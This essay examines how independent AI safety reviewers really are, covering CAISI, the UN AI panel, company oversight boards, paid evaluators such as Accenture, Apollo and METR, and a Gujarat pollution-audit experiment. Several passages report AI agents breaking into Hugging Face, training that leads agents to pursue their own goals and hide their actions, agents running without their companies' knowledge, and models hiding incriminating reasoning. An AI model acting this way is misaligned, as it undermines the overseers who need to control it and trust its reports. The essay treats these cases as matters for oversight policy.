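CAISI began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. In 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reorganised it at Trump's direction and set its present role within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST (2025) described the centre as industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing and research. That is a reasonable job for a government office, but it requires good relations with the companies whose faults the centre is supposed to find.

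CAISI's recent trouble has come from the government. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run it, then dropped him. According to a letter to Lutnick from the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna (Khanna, 2026), Burns was removed on his fourth day in the job. A department official told The Daily Signal that it had decided to go in a different direction (*Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, 2026). The *Washington Post*'s explanation, repeated in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, was that the White House had realised Burns used to work for Anthropic, which was in a bitter dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models.

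CAISI could have addressed the reasonable concern about Burns judging his former employer's models by keeping him out of decisions about Anthropic. If the *Post* was right, the government removed a reviewer because of its quarrel with a developer, and his successors would know that they could lose the job for the same reason.

The next director, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's science office in Trump's first term. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that he resigned in July, three months after taking over. The head of the parent agency, Arvind Raman, became acting director. By November the centre still had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the centre, by then renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence,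 had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

Informal reporting can be harmless, and the White House has good reasons to want to know quickly if a new model is dangerous. But informal reporting also lets political staff comment on findings before anyone else sees them, and leaves no clear record of whether they did.

CAISI's best-known adverse findings concern Chinese models. In autumn 2025 it reported that DeepSeek's models were easier to misuse than American ones and repeated Chinese government narratives more often. The findings may well be right, but they suited a government that wanted American AI to win. Russia's licensed parties were similarly free to attack local officials.

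In his August letter, Khanna complained that the centre had stopped publishing information on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, even though its government should have liked those findings. Disorganisation may explain the silence better than a wish to protect American developers.

The centre has also found faults in American products. In September 2025, OpenAI disclosed that CAISI had found two security weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI fixed within one business day. This kind of help is valuable, but the public learned about it because OpenAI chose to announce it.

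Outsiders also know little about the rules for testing. The White House completed a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities in August 2026, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). A month later, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that the government still had not released it. Without it, outsiders cannot tell whether a model that passed met a demanding standard or an easy one.

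### The United Nations scientific panel

No single person or government appoints the members of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied. The secretary-general, António Guterres, proposed 40 of them, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026. No country may have more than two members. The UN's *FAQ* states that the panel's findings are not subject to UN review or approval, and that the panel has no power to set or enforce rules.

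So many governments are involved that no single one can easily fill the panel with its supporters, although each may still worry about members who support its rivals. The United States voted against the appointments, and Euronews (2026) reported the objection that the panel goes beyond the UN's mandate. Ukraine abstained because of the Russian nominee. Its representative said the nominee had close links with Russian institutions and helped to manage a large state-owned bank (UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*).

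The rules for the panel's work are weaker than the rules for choosing its members. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* explains that governments couldn't agree on detailed principles, so they adopted a vague resolution that left open how the panel would set its procedures. The UN's climate panel leaves such rules to an assembly of its member governments. That has a drawback, because those governments also approve the summary of each climate report line by line.

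Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, examined the panel's first report in July. The report named the panel's funders as Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, but gave no amounts or conditions and no declarations of individual members' interests. Tucker and colleagues stressed that these omissions were "not evidence of capture", but they wanted the declarations published and a standing committee that could keep members out of work in which they had a conflict. Their own article shows how hard such ties are to avoid. Dignum served on the UN body that recommended creating the panel, and the site that published the article has received money from the Omidyar Network. The article discloses both ties at the end, which is the kind of disclosure they wanted from the panel.

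On 21 September the panel published a brief on the OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face that summer. It concluded that stopping this incident did not guarantee that people could reliably control such agents. The United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026) described the immediate lesson as a failure of basic cybersecurity. It described the more serious one as a problem with current training methods, which can lead agents to adopt their own goals and hide what they do, a criticism that applies well beyond OpenAI.

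Four days later, the British news site Byline Times published an investigation, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* (Ahmed, 2026), which reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, the "AI giants" it had assessed. According to the headline, the UN responded by acknowledging conflicts of interest.

That acknowledgement matters, but it doesn't show that anyone changed a finding. Guterres had told the members at the outset that they served in a personal capacity, independent of any government, company or institution, and that conflict-of-interest safeguards would protect this independence (United Nations). Requiring 40 AI experts to disclose their interests should turn up some conflicts. The public needs to know which members had conflicts and whether they stayed out of the relevant work.

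The September brief counts against the theory that these ties made the panel tame, but less than it first appears to. Although it criticised OpenAI as world leaders were gathering in New York, the break-in was already public, so the panel revealed no secret. Some wealthy donors also both invest in AI companies and worry about AI risk, so an alarming report might please them. Tucker and colleagues noticed that the panel's first report gave catastrophic risks more space than the everyday harms of existing systems, in line with the research interests of the panel's most prominent members. If the donors had any influence, it may have affected which subjects the panel chose more than how harshly it treated them.

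### Yoshua Bengio's many posts

The most prominent of those members is Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner who chairs the UN panel jointly with the journalist Maria Ressa. Kahl (2026) lists his other posts in *One Expert, Many Seats*. He chaired the International AI Safety Report, which the British government commissioned, and had authority over its scope and writers. He sits on the scientific panel for the European Union's AI Act, chairs the group that advises Canada's AI safety institute, and is an adviser to the UK institute's Alignment Project.

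Two payments raise questions about how these roles interact. In April 2025 the British government gave notice of a £720,000 contract, without competition, for Mila, the research institute that Bengio founded in Quebec, because the safety report needed staff who answered to its chair. The Alignment Project later awarded up to £697,756 over 21 months to LawZero, a nonprofit he also founded. Bengio leads the funded research, but the money goes to the organisation rather than to him.

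The government has replied to some of this in the House of Lords. A minister confirmed that officials had assessed conflicts of interest before awarding the Mila contract, but did not say whether they would publish even a summary of the assessment. In October 2026 the government said that the Alignment Project's advisers have no role in choosing which applicants get money, but it did not answer a question about what interests they had declared or whether any had stepped aside. The project published its first call for applications on the day it announced its advisers, so if they helped shape the call, they did so before then. Kahl directs his questions at the institutions and makes no allegation against Bengio.

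Bengio doesn't look like a tame critic of developers. He publicly criticises how they train their models, and he could lose any of these posts without losing his reputation. He looks less independent of the British government, which has commissioned his work, taken his advice and funded institutes he founded.

There is also a risk of counting one person's judgement several times. In the earlier example, an objection from Reviewer A raised the estimated chance of a serious flaw from 20% to 80%. The same objection from a second, equally good and fully independent reviewer would raise it to about 98%. If the second reviewer only repeated the first one's opinion, it would stay at 80%. The UN panel has 40 members and the other bodies have their own experts, so Bengio's presence does not make their judgements identical. But if they agree with him and with each other, their agreement is somewhat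 weaker evidence than it appears.

### The boards that developers create

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has more formal power than most bodies created by developers. Its five members have no financial stake in the company and can choose and remove some of its directors (Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*) through a special class of shares. The trustees could at first elect one of five directors, and that number would grow to a majority of the board (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023).

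Anthropic chose the first trustees. The trustees now choose their successors "in consultation with Anthropic" (Anthropic). Consultation gives the company less influence than appointing them would, but perhaps enough to discourage the choice of someone it strongly disliked. The original design also lets a large enough majority of shareholders change the Trust without the trustees' consent.

As far as the record shows, the Trust has used its power only to appoint directors. Its 2026 appointment of Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, gave the Trust's appointees a majority on the seven-member board (Anthropic). Its other appointees were Jay Kreps, Reed Hastings and Chris Liddell. All four have held senior posts at large companies, and none was known as a critic of Anthropic. They may be excellent directors, but their appointments don't show whether the trustees would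 pick somebody the company's leaders didn't want.

The Trust can't block a release itself. If the trustees thought a model was unsafe, they would have to persuade the directors or replace them, and the new directors would then have to overrule the chief executive. That might work in a long dispute about the company's direction, but it is a slow way to stop an imminent launch.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can act faster, by requiring changes to a model or halting its release. OpenAI's board created it in May 2024 and included the chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman left the committee that September, when Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. Since OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, it has been a committee of the nonprofit that controls the company. The attorneys general of California and Delaware made the committee's authority a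 condition of accepting the restructuring, so OpenAI can't quietly abolish it.

The board still chooses the committee's members from among its own directors. At the time of the restructuring, all the nonprofit's directors except Kolter also sat on the board of the company, which profits from releases. Kolter could attend the company board's meetings.

Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that the committee could ask OpenAI to delay a release until it had dealt with a problem. He declined to say whether the committee had ever stopped a release or required changes, because its proceedings are confidential. The public therefore cannot tell whether it regularly forces improvements or approves everything. Anyone can see whom Anthropic's Trust appoints, but not whether those directors have ever opposed management.

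On 26 March 2019, Google announced an outside ethics council of eight people who would advise it on AI but could not block a product. One soon declined to serve. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against another, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender people and immigration. Google cancelled the council on 4 April, before its first meeting, so its members' independence was never tested. The employees had no formal role in the council, but they had a large effect on Google's plans, and the company couldn't easily replace them all.

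## Reviewers paid or funded by the companies

On 18 September 2026, Anthropic announced that the consulting firm Accenture would place evaluators inside the company to red-team its newest models and test their safeguards. Anthropic will pay for the work directly. In *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026), Stanciuc noted that the same announcement called pooled or government funding preferable, and added that neither exists yet.

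The argument against letting a developer pay its reviewer can fail at every step. The argument is that the developer can stop paying, the reviewer needs the money, and the reviewer knows which findings the developer would like, so the reviewer's findings will favor the developer even without a bribe or threat.

A developer can't easily stop paying if it has committed a fixed sum for several years, or if it pays into a common fund and somebody else picks the reviewer. A reviewer with fifty clients can afford to lose one. Even a reviewer that badly needs the money may decide against a false report if there is a good chance that someone will repeat the tests and expose it.

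The claim that the reviewer knows what the developer wants is open to question, because a developer may want different things in private and in public. Companies pay security firms to break into their systems, and a firm that never found a way in would seem like poor value. A developer about to release a model has the same reason to want to hear about problems before hackers find them, but it is less keen to have them published a week before a share sale. A paid reviewer might therefore be frank with its client and much gentler in what it publishes.

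However, findings can favor developers even if every reviewer is honest, because developers decide whom to hire again. In the earlier example, Reviewers A and C see the same evidence, but C needs stronger evidence before it objects. A objects to 20% of all models and C to 9.6%. If developers drop any reviewer that objects, A will have kept about 11% of its clients after ten reviews, and C about 36%. C would then do most of the reviewing, even though neither reviewer changed its findings to please clients.

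### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that tested what happens when a company stops choosing and paying its auditor.

Since 1996, Gujarat had required factories with a high potential for pollution to hire private auditors, who visited three times a year, measured emissions and reported to the state regulator. An auditor could lose its certificate for a false report, and couldn't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But the plants shopped around for auditors, and reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. Doing the work properly at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000, so presumably many auditors were not taking all the measurements they reported.

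The researchers worked with the regulator and studied all 473 plants in two industrial regions that were subject to these audits. They randomly chose about half of the plants for a new system, which differed from the old one in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
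- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeats. The least accurate quarter got 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half got 52,500.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at plants under the old system, where auditors did not expect it. The auditors had reported that only 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, but the repeat readings showed that 59% did. Auditors who invented readings apparently preferred ones that would pass without looking too good, since nearly three quarters of the auditors' figures fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the repeat readings.

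Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut such false reports by about 80%. False reports continued, though, since 39% of the new system's particle readings still fell just below the limit, compared with only 14% of the repeat readings. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported higher pollution at the plants that were not paying them, so the improvement did not come just from better firms joining the new system.

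The plants under the new system also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at plants under the old system, mostly because they released less water pollution. The difference is partly due to a few extremely dirty plants under the old system. It shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations if their readings are capped, although Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think those readings were real.

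Nearly all of the reduction came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, probably because plants slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened to close plants or cut off their electricity in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

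The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid. Reported pollution rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses had a separate effect, but the researchers had not randomised that comparison. They also argue that the changes depend on each other. A plant that still chooses its auditor can look for a lenient one, even if a fund pays. Repeating the readings doesn't solve this if plants still do the hiring, because a reputation for leniency still brings auditors business.

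Supporters of a common fund for AI evaluators can therefore cite Gujarat as evidence for the whole package of reforms, but not for a fund alone. The repeat readings would be the hardest part to copy, because Gujarat had legal limits in milligrams and standard ways to measure them, while AI has no agreed threshold for most dangers. A second team could repeat an attack on a chatbot far more easily than it could check a judgement that a company's safety culture is sound.

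### Drug trials and credit ratings

The auditors in Gujarat made up numbers, but a sponsor's money can also affect research that contains no false data. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues for the medical research organisation Cochrane, combined 75 papers that compared drug and medical device studies with different sponsors. Studies sponsored by the manufacturer were 27% more likely than others to find that the product worked, and 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 60 out of 100 independent studies found that a drug worked, about 76 out of 100 company studies would.

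The companies' studies scored no worse than the others on the usual quality checklists. One explanation is that companies sponsor studies of products they already expect to succeed. Another is that the checklists miss important choices, such as testing a new drug against a low dose of its rival or leaving a disappointing trial unpublished.

The second explanation is a warning for AI, because a developer can make similar choices. If it decides which version of a model a reviewer tests, for how long and on what subjects, it could get a flattering report even from an honest reviewer. Repeating the tests would give the same results, so it would not reveal the problem.

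Credit ratings allow a closer comparison, because two agencies often rate the same company. Most agencies charge the company whose debt they rate, but a few charge the investors who might buy it. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Strobl and Xia that compared one agency of each kind. The agency paid by the companies tended to give higher ratings, and the gap was wider where it seemed to have more business at stake. A difference in method alone would not explain why the gap was wider in those cases.

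They also cite a study by Griffin and Tang of a single agency that rated complicated bundles of debt. The agency's internal surveillance team judged these more accurately than the team closer to the business, but the agency had sold the second team's judgement. The size of the disagreement between the teams predicted later downgrades.

### How money reaches AI reviewers

Fees are only one of the ways in which a reviewer of AI models can depend on a developer's money.

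| Form of money | Why a reviewer might go easy | What would reduce the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Fees | The client may hire someone else next time | Many clients, or an outside fund that also chooses the reviewer |
| Free use of models | The research might be unaffordable at full price | Donors who would cover the cost |
| Grants or investments from a developer | The developer may not give again, or may gain influence as a part-owner | Refusing the money |
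| Donations from a developer's investors or staff | The donor's wealth may depend on the developer | Many unrelated donors |
| Shares held by the reviewer's staff | A bad report could lower their value | Selling them, or staying out of the review |
| Hopes of later work or a takeover | It is unwise to annoy a future client or buyer | Limits on dealings after the review |

Shares can matter far more than fees. At the $2 trillion valuation mentioned in reports on Anthropic's prospectus, a former employee who held 0.001% of the company would have shares worth $20 million. A review that lowered the share price by 5% would cost that person $1 million.

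Accenture mainly earns fees. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. Accenture as a whole could easily do without Anthropic's money, because even if Anthropic's whole share went to Accenture, it would be about $200 million a year, less than 0.3% of Accenture's roughly $70 billion in annual revenue.

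A reviewer may not be independent of a client even if that client provides little of its revenue. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $52 million from the energy company Enron, well under 1% of its worldwide revenue, and it still approved accounts that hid Enron's enormous debts. The firm could have survived losing Enron, but the Houston partners who handled Enron had much more to lose. Faculty, a specialist AI business within Accenture, will lead the work on Anthropic, and Faculty's managers may care about this client more than Accenture's shareholders do.

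Stanciuc reports that Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers. A finding that Anthropic's models were unsafe would be awkward for a firm that had deployed them so widely, though as a big customer it also has good reason to want to know if they are.

On the day of the Accenture announcement, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations published an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They ask that embedded evaluators have no other significant commercial business with the developer, accept no payment that depends on their findings, and have secure funding even if those findings are unflattering. Accenture does not meet the condition about other business. That condition is sensible, though signatories such as the head of Transluce and a member of METR's staff have an interest in it, because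 their organisations might otherwise lose work to firms like Accenture.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) later stated that evaluators should hold no shares in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Whether Accenture meets these criteria depends on how easily its programmers could switch to a rival's tool.

### Goodfire and Apollo Research

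On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Goodfire studies what happens inside a model as it produces an answer, and has built a software platform for this work. Its researchers will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. Their work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the extra help but thought the arrangement looked a lot like contract work.

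He also relays a report by the technology publication The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned the idea down because it thought it could be more valuable on its own, which suggests that its founders want more than a quick sale. But a company that has attracted one such approach can expect others, and publishing a harsh report on the likeliest buyer could lose it a lucrative sale.

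Goodfire also has a tie to one of OpenAI's rivals, Anthropic, which it named as an investor when it announced a $50 million funding round in April 2025. If that investment has any influence, it might make Goodfire harsher on OpenAI, which would be no better for the accuracy of its reports than leniency.

Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their developers, defends charging fees in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). It argues that evaluators deserve fair pay and says it generally asks clients for the market rate, at least until the field finds a better system. It refuses payment that depends on the result and takes no other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. It also keeps staff with a financial interest in a developer out of that developer's evaluation.

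These are good rules for dealing with bribes, gifts and shares, but they do not deal with the wish to be hired again, which no evaluator that lives on fees can easily give up. In September 2026, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* argued that outsiders cannot test models properly without access like an employee's, and added that Apollo had been preparing to become an embedded evaluator. Less than two months later, Apollo had an agreement to put a team of six inside OpenAI for four months. The argument may well be right, since some dangerous behaviour appears long before a model is finished, but it was also an argument for buying more of Apollo's services.

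### METR, which takes no fees

METR has gone further than the others in avoiding developers' money. It says it has never accepted funding from AI companies and cannot take donations from people who work at frontier AI companies, or donations made at those people's direction. Most of its funding comes from donations by foundations and individuals. The UK AI Security Institute also funds it, and a small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European Union's AI Office.

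In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months for work that includes risk assessments and investigations of AI incidents. No developer can threaten that funding by cancelling a contract.

METR makes heavy use of free access to developers' models, both for its evaluations and for general research and engineering. With $71 million in commitments, it could probably pay for much of the access that is sold publicly, but it would still need permission to see unreleased models.

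This need for access affected a METR report on whether AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without their companies' knowledge. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) acknowledges that METR's work relies on "strong working relationships with companies", and that this influenced the project's design and some smaller decisions. METR sometimes left out an unflattering claim because it was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main conclusions, which METR stands by.

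Each omission is defensible, since a careful report should leave out weak claims. But METR presents the omissions as part of its account of how its relationships with companies affected the work. It may have held unflattering claims to a higher standard than flattering ones. METR deserves credit for admitting this, and the admission shows that a reviewer can still depend on companies that pay it no fees.

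METR has nevertheless criticised companies that give it access. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR concluded that a report Anthropic published in February 2026 did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of models that automate AI research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its models, which METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk, for reasons including its sample size and the framing of its questions. METR was criticising Anthropic's argument and had not found the models dangerous, but a reviewer that only wanted to keep Anthropic happy would be unlikely to publish such a criticism.

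### Bak-Coleman on shared donors and staff

The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman thinks rules about fees miss the larger problem. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), he examined who funds and staffs the twelve organisations in the AI Evaluator Forum, the group behind the September letter. He found that many belong to the same network, in which billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move among all three.

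One of his examples is Rajiv Dattani, a board member and former chief operating officer of METR, who was also a founding adviser at Transluce. Another is Page Hedley, who runs a standards organisation called Guidelight. Hedley advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and then directed the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy, which manages funds for donors. METR lists Longview's pooled funds among its supporters.

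Some of METR's other donors also have ties to AI developers. METR has received money on the recommendation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main backer is Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype who led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. METR turns down gifts from Anthropic engineers but accepts this money linked to Tallinn, who may have far more at stake in the company. Another donor, Schmidt Sciences, was founded by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy.

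Bak-Coleman applies METR's own test to these ties. Under METR's conflict-of-interest policy, staff should write down any potential conflicts in full and ask whether a reasonable outsider who read them would have "materially less trust in the assessment". He asks readers to imagine that the companies were BP and Shell, and that a charity funded by their investors had set up the groups that inspected them. Few people would consider those inspectors independent just because a charity, rather than the investors themselves, had set them up.

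The comparison is powerful, but oil investors rarely give millions to people who warn that oil might end civilisation. Several of the big donors to AI safety do believe something like that about AI, and some invested in Anthropic because they hoped it would be more careful than its rivals. An evaluator funded by such a donor cannot be sure which findings the donor would prefer, because a frightening report might both hurt the donor's shares and confirm the donor's views.

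Bak-Coleman shows that the ties exist, but his evidence cannot show how far they change what evaluators report, because he does not compare the findings of closely connected and unconnected evaluators. Strobl and Xia made that kind of comparison for rating agencies. Bak-Coleman would probably reply that this is beside the point, because he is also asking whether the public can be expected to trust the evaluators, and even an entirely honest evaluator could fail that test.

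He also expects people to reply that some donors have moved their shares into charitable vehicles and that former employees have sold theirs. He finds this unpersuasive because his complaint is about the structure, not individuals. These steps do address part of the worry, since someone who would give away any gain has less reason to protect the share price, but they don't address friendships, shared beliefs or the hope of a job.

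Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work formerly called Open Philanthropy, has a conflict-of-interest rule that forbids its staff to trade shares in companies on a restricted list. The rule covers the people who recommend grants, but the organization's main donor, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic.

### Are the evaluators too friendly or too hostile?

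Many grantees of shared donors have criticised frontier companies, which suggests that shared donors do not make people tame. Several people with Open Philanthropy grants were among the graders for the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index in December 2024, in which no company got an overall grade better than C. Several also signed a public letter that year, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which accused AI companies of having strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight.

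This is decent evidence that the donor did not demand silence, but it does not show how many other grantees kept quiet. An evaluator who hopes to be invited back also risks more by reporting an adverse finding than a grantee does by criticizing the industry in public. METR's review of Anthropic's report is better evidence about such evaluators, although it is only one case.

The Foundation for Freedom Online, a US group that campaigns against what it regards as censorship, makes the opposite complaint. *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026), which it published nine days after Amodei's September essay, argues that evaluators are becoming a partisan class of overseers who claim to care only about safety. It compares them with the researchers who advised social media companies on disinformation, and objects to the political views of METR's leader. In its account, evaluators publicise alarming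 incidents, charities pay journalists to cover them, and the resulting fear gives evaluators more power.

Criticism from both sides doesn't show that the evaluators are about right, because the two complaints are partly compatible. An evaluator could exaggerate the danger of AI in general and still be too lenient toward the particular company that hosted it. The Foundation for Freedom Online also shares Bak-Coleman's main objection, that investors in AI companies support the institutions that assess those companies.

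The complaints imply different errors. If evaluators are too close to the companies, independent teams that repeat their work should find faults they missed or played down. If evaluators are ideological opponents of the industry, other teams should often fail to reproduce the dangers they report. Gujarat settled a similar dispute by having someone else retake the readings. Nobody has repeated AI evaluators' work at any significant scale, so for now both sides argue mainly from the evaluators' biographies and donor lists.

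The donors may have more influence over what evaluators study than over what they find. METR's stated purpose is to find out whether developers might lose control of their models, and it would presumably publish whatever it learned. A job applicant who fears that a chatbot will unfairly reject her would need a different evaluator, and the same donors might not want to fund one.

### The child-safety coalition that OpenAI funded

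The reviewers in all these cases at least know where the money comes from, whereas some child-safety groups in the United States agreed to support a campaign without knowing who was behind it.

On 9 January 2026, OpenAI and the child advocacy group Common Sense Media (2026) announced joint support for a California ballot measure, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act, after previously backing competing proposals. The combined measure would require AI companies to work out which users are children and protect them from manipulation and targeted advertising. KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner* reports that it would also require annual independent safety audits. KQED called the alliance surprising because OpenAI's lobbyists had opposed a similar bill that Common Sense Media co-sponsored the year before. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, told KQED that the partnership was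 very appealing to the company.

Other advocates asked OpenAI to withdraw the measure. In a March letter, the privacy group EPIC (2026) and a coalition of child-safety and civil society organisations argued that its protections were too narrow, that it limited families' ability to sue, and that it would let the companies responsible for harm write the rules.

The Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition asked organisations to endorse a set of child-safety policies that closely resembled legislation OpenAI was supporting. The San Francisco Standard found that OpenAI was behind the coalition and that several of the people the coalition had approached did not know this. Wilkins, in *Nonprofit Research Groups Disturbed*, retells the Standard's findings and describes the coalition as a front group founded by lawyers working for OpenAI. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Pledged $10 Million in Secret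 Funding*, the coalition did not disclose in its outreach or public materials that OpenAI was its main funder.

OpenAI had not hidden its support for the ballot measure, and a careful reader could have connected the company to the coalition. The local television station NBC Bay Area reported that OpenAI was "joining forces" with the coalition, according to the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *OpenAI Joins Coalition to Help Keep Kids Safe When Using Artificial Intelligence*. But that wording suggests that OpenAI was joining someone else's campaign. An organiser at a small charity who received an email about protecting children would have had little reason to investigate who had paid for it.

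The coalition was closer to the National Smokers Alliance than to METR, and it did not review OpenAI's models. It is still relevant to the argument about funding, which assumes that the recipient knows what the payer wants. These organisers did not know there was a payer with an interest in the result, so they could not have been trying to please it. OpenAI's coalition could get their support anyway by deciding what the proposals contained and which groups to ask.

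The missing information mattered to the organisers. One anonymously described "a very grimy feeling" to the Standard, and at least two organisations withdrew their support. Josh Golin, who runs the nonprofit Fairplay for Kids, found out about OpenAI's role before signing and declined to join.

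## What reviewers may see and publish

METR took no payment from OpenAI for investigating how the company's agents had broken into Hugging Face. But OpenAI decided which dates and questions the investigation would cover and which non-public details METR could publish. A reviewer that takes no money from a developer can still fail to check it, either because the reviewer never sees a fault or because it isn't allowed to describe one it has seen.

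Limits on what reviewers may see or publish can leave the public with a reassuring report even when everyone involved is honest. A developer might hand over a finished model but withhold its training records, and a careful reviewer could then truthfully report that it found nothing serious. Or a reviewer might find a problem in confidential records but have to cut the passage under its contract.

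### Levels of access and disclosure

Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, point out that outside evaluators have mostly tested frontier models through a remote interface. Such tests show what a model can do, but not how the developer's own staff use it or how closely they monitor it. Evaluators can be given much more access than this.

| Level of access | What the reviewer can use | What it still cannot check |
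|---|---|---|
| Public interface | The released model, as any customer gets it | Anything that happened before release |
| Early access | An unreleased version, for days or weeks | What the model would do without its safeguards |
| Deeper access to the model | A version without safeguards, and the model's written reasoning | How the developer trained it |
| Documents and interviews | Internal reports, written answers, talks with some staff | Whatever nobody thought to mention |
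| Employee-like access | Systems, staff and documents | Matters outside the agreed subject |

Real arrangements mix these levels. The last level is also vague, since some employees, such as those in marketing, can't read training records. Charnock and colleagues therefore specify employees who carry out similar risk assessments for the developer, or its senior alignment researchers.

They also distinguish four levels of disclosure. The public may learn nothing about a review, only that it took place, a summary of its findings, or a detailed account of its methods, evidence and limits. Disclosing only that a review took place can mislead people. If a developer truthfully announces that a respected nonprofit examined its model, many readers will assume that the nonprofit was satisfied.

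A reviewer can have a lot of access but very little freedom to publish. Bank supervisors are in roughly this position, but they can order a bank to change its behaviour. A reviewer without that power depends much more on what it may tell the public.

### From o3 to GPT-5.6 Sol

METR got access to OpenAI's o3 about three weeks before its release in April 2025. It had less time than it had spent on an earlier model, o1, and warned that it would probably have gotten better performance from o3 with more effort. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that outside assessors had received early versions of o3 as well as the final launch candidates. Both accounts can be true, but early versions are of limited use to testers without time to study them.

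For GPT-5, released that August, METR also used what it calls an assurance checklist, a list of assumptions for the developer to confirm, such as that it did not train the model to hide an ability. METR's Lucas Sato later wrote that the published evaluation had left out details of the checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report. He wrote that none of this had affected the conclusions.

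METR saw much more when it reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on "sabotage risk", the chance that the company's Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models would act on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared an unredacted draft with a small METR team on 20 August 2025, and a draft of its internal review shortly afterwards. METR sent a checklist, then asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, to check whether their accounts differed. Anthropic asked for volunteers on its internal Slack. By publication in late October, METR had done only one interview, in which it noticed no substantial inconsistency.

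One interview is a weak test, but METR's written questions led Anthropic to revise parts of its report. Anthropic had first answered that its training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure matters because it can teach a model to hide incriminating reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again and found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible. A reviewer with access only to the finished model would have had little chance of discovering this.

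Anthropic also invited METR to comment publicly on the passages Anthropic planned to remove from its report. METR considered how much was being cut, whether the stated reasons were good, whether the cuts were fairly balanced against the public's interest, and whether they affected METR's disagreements with the report. It concluded that the cuts were fairly small and justified on balance. Anthropic could also check METR's review before publication, and changed nothing.

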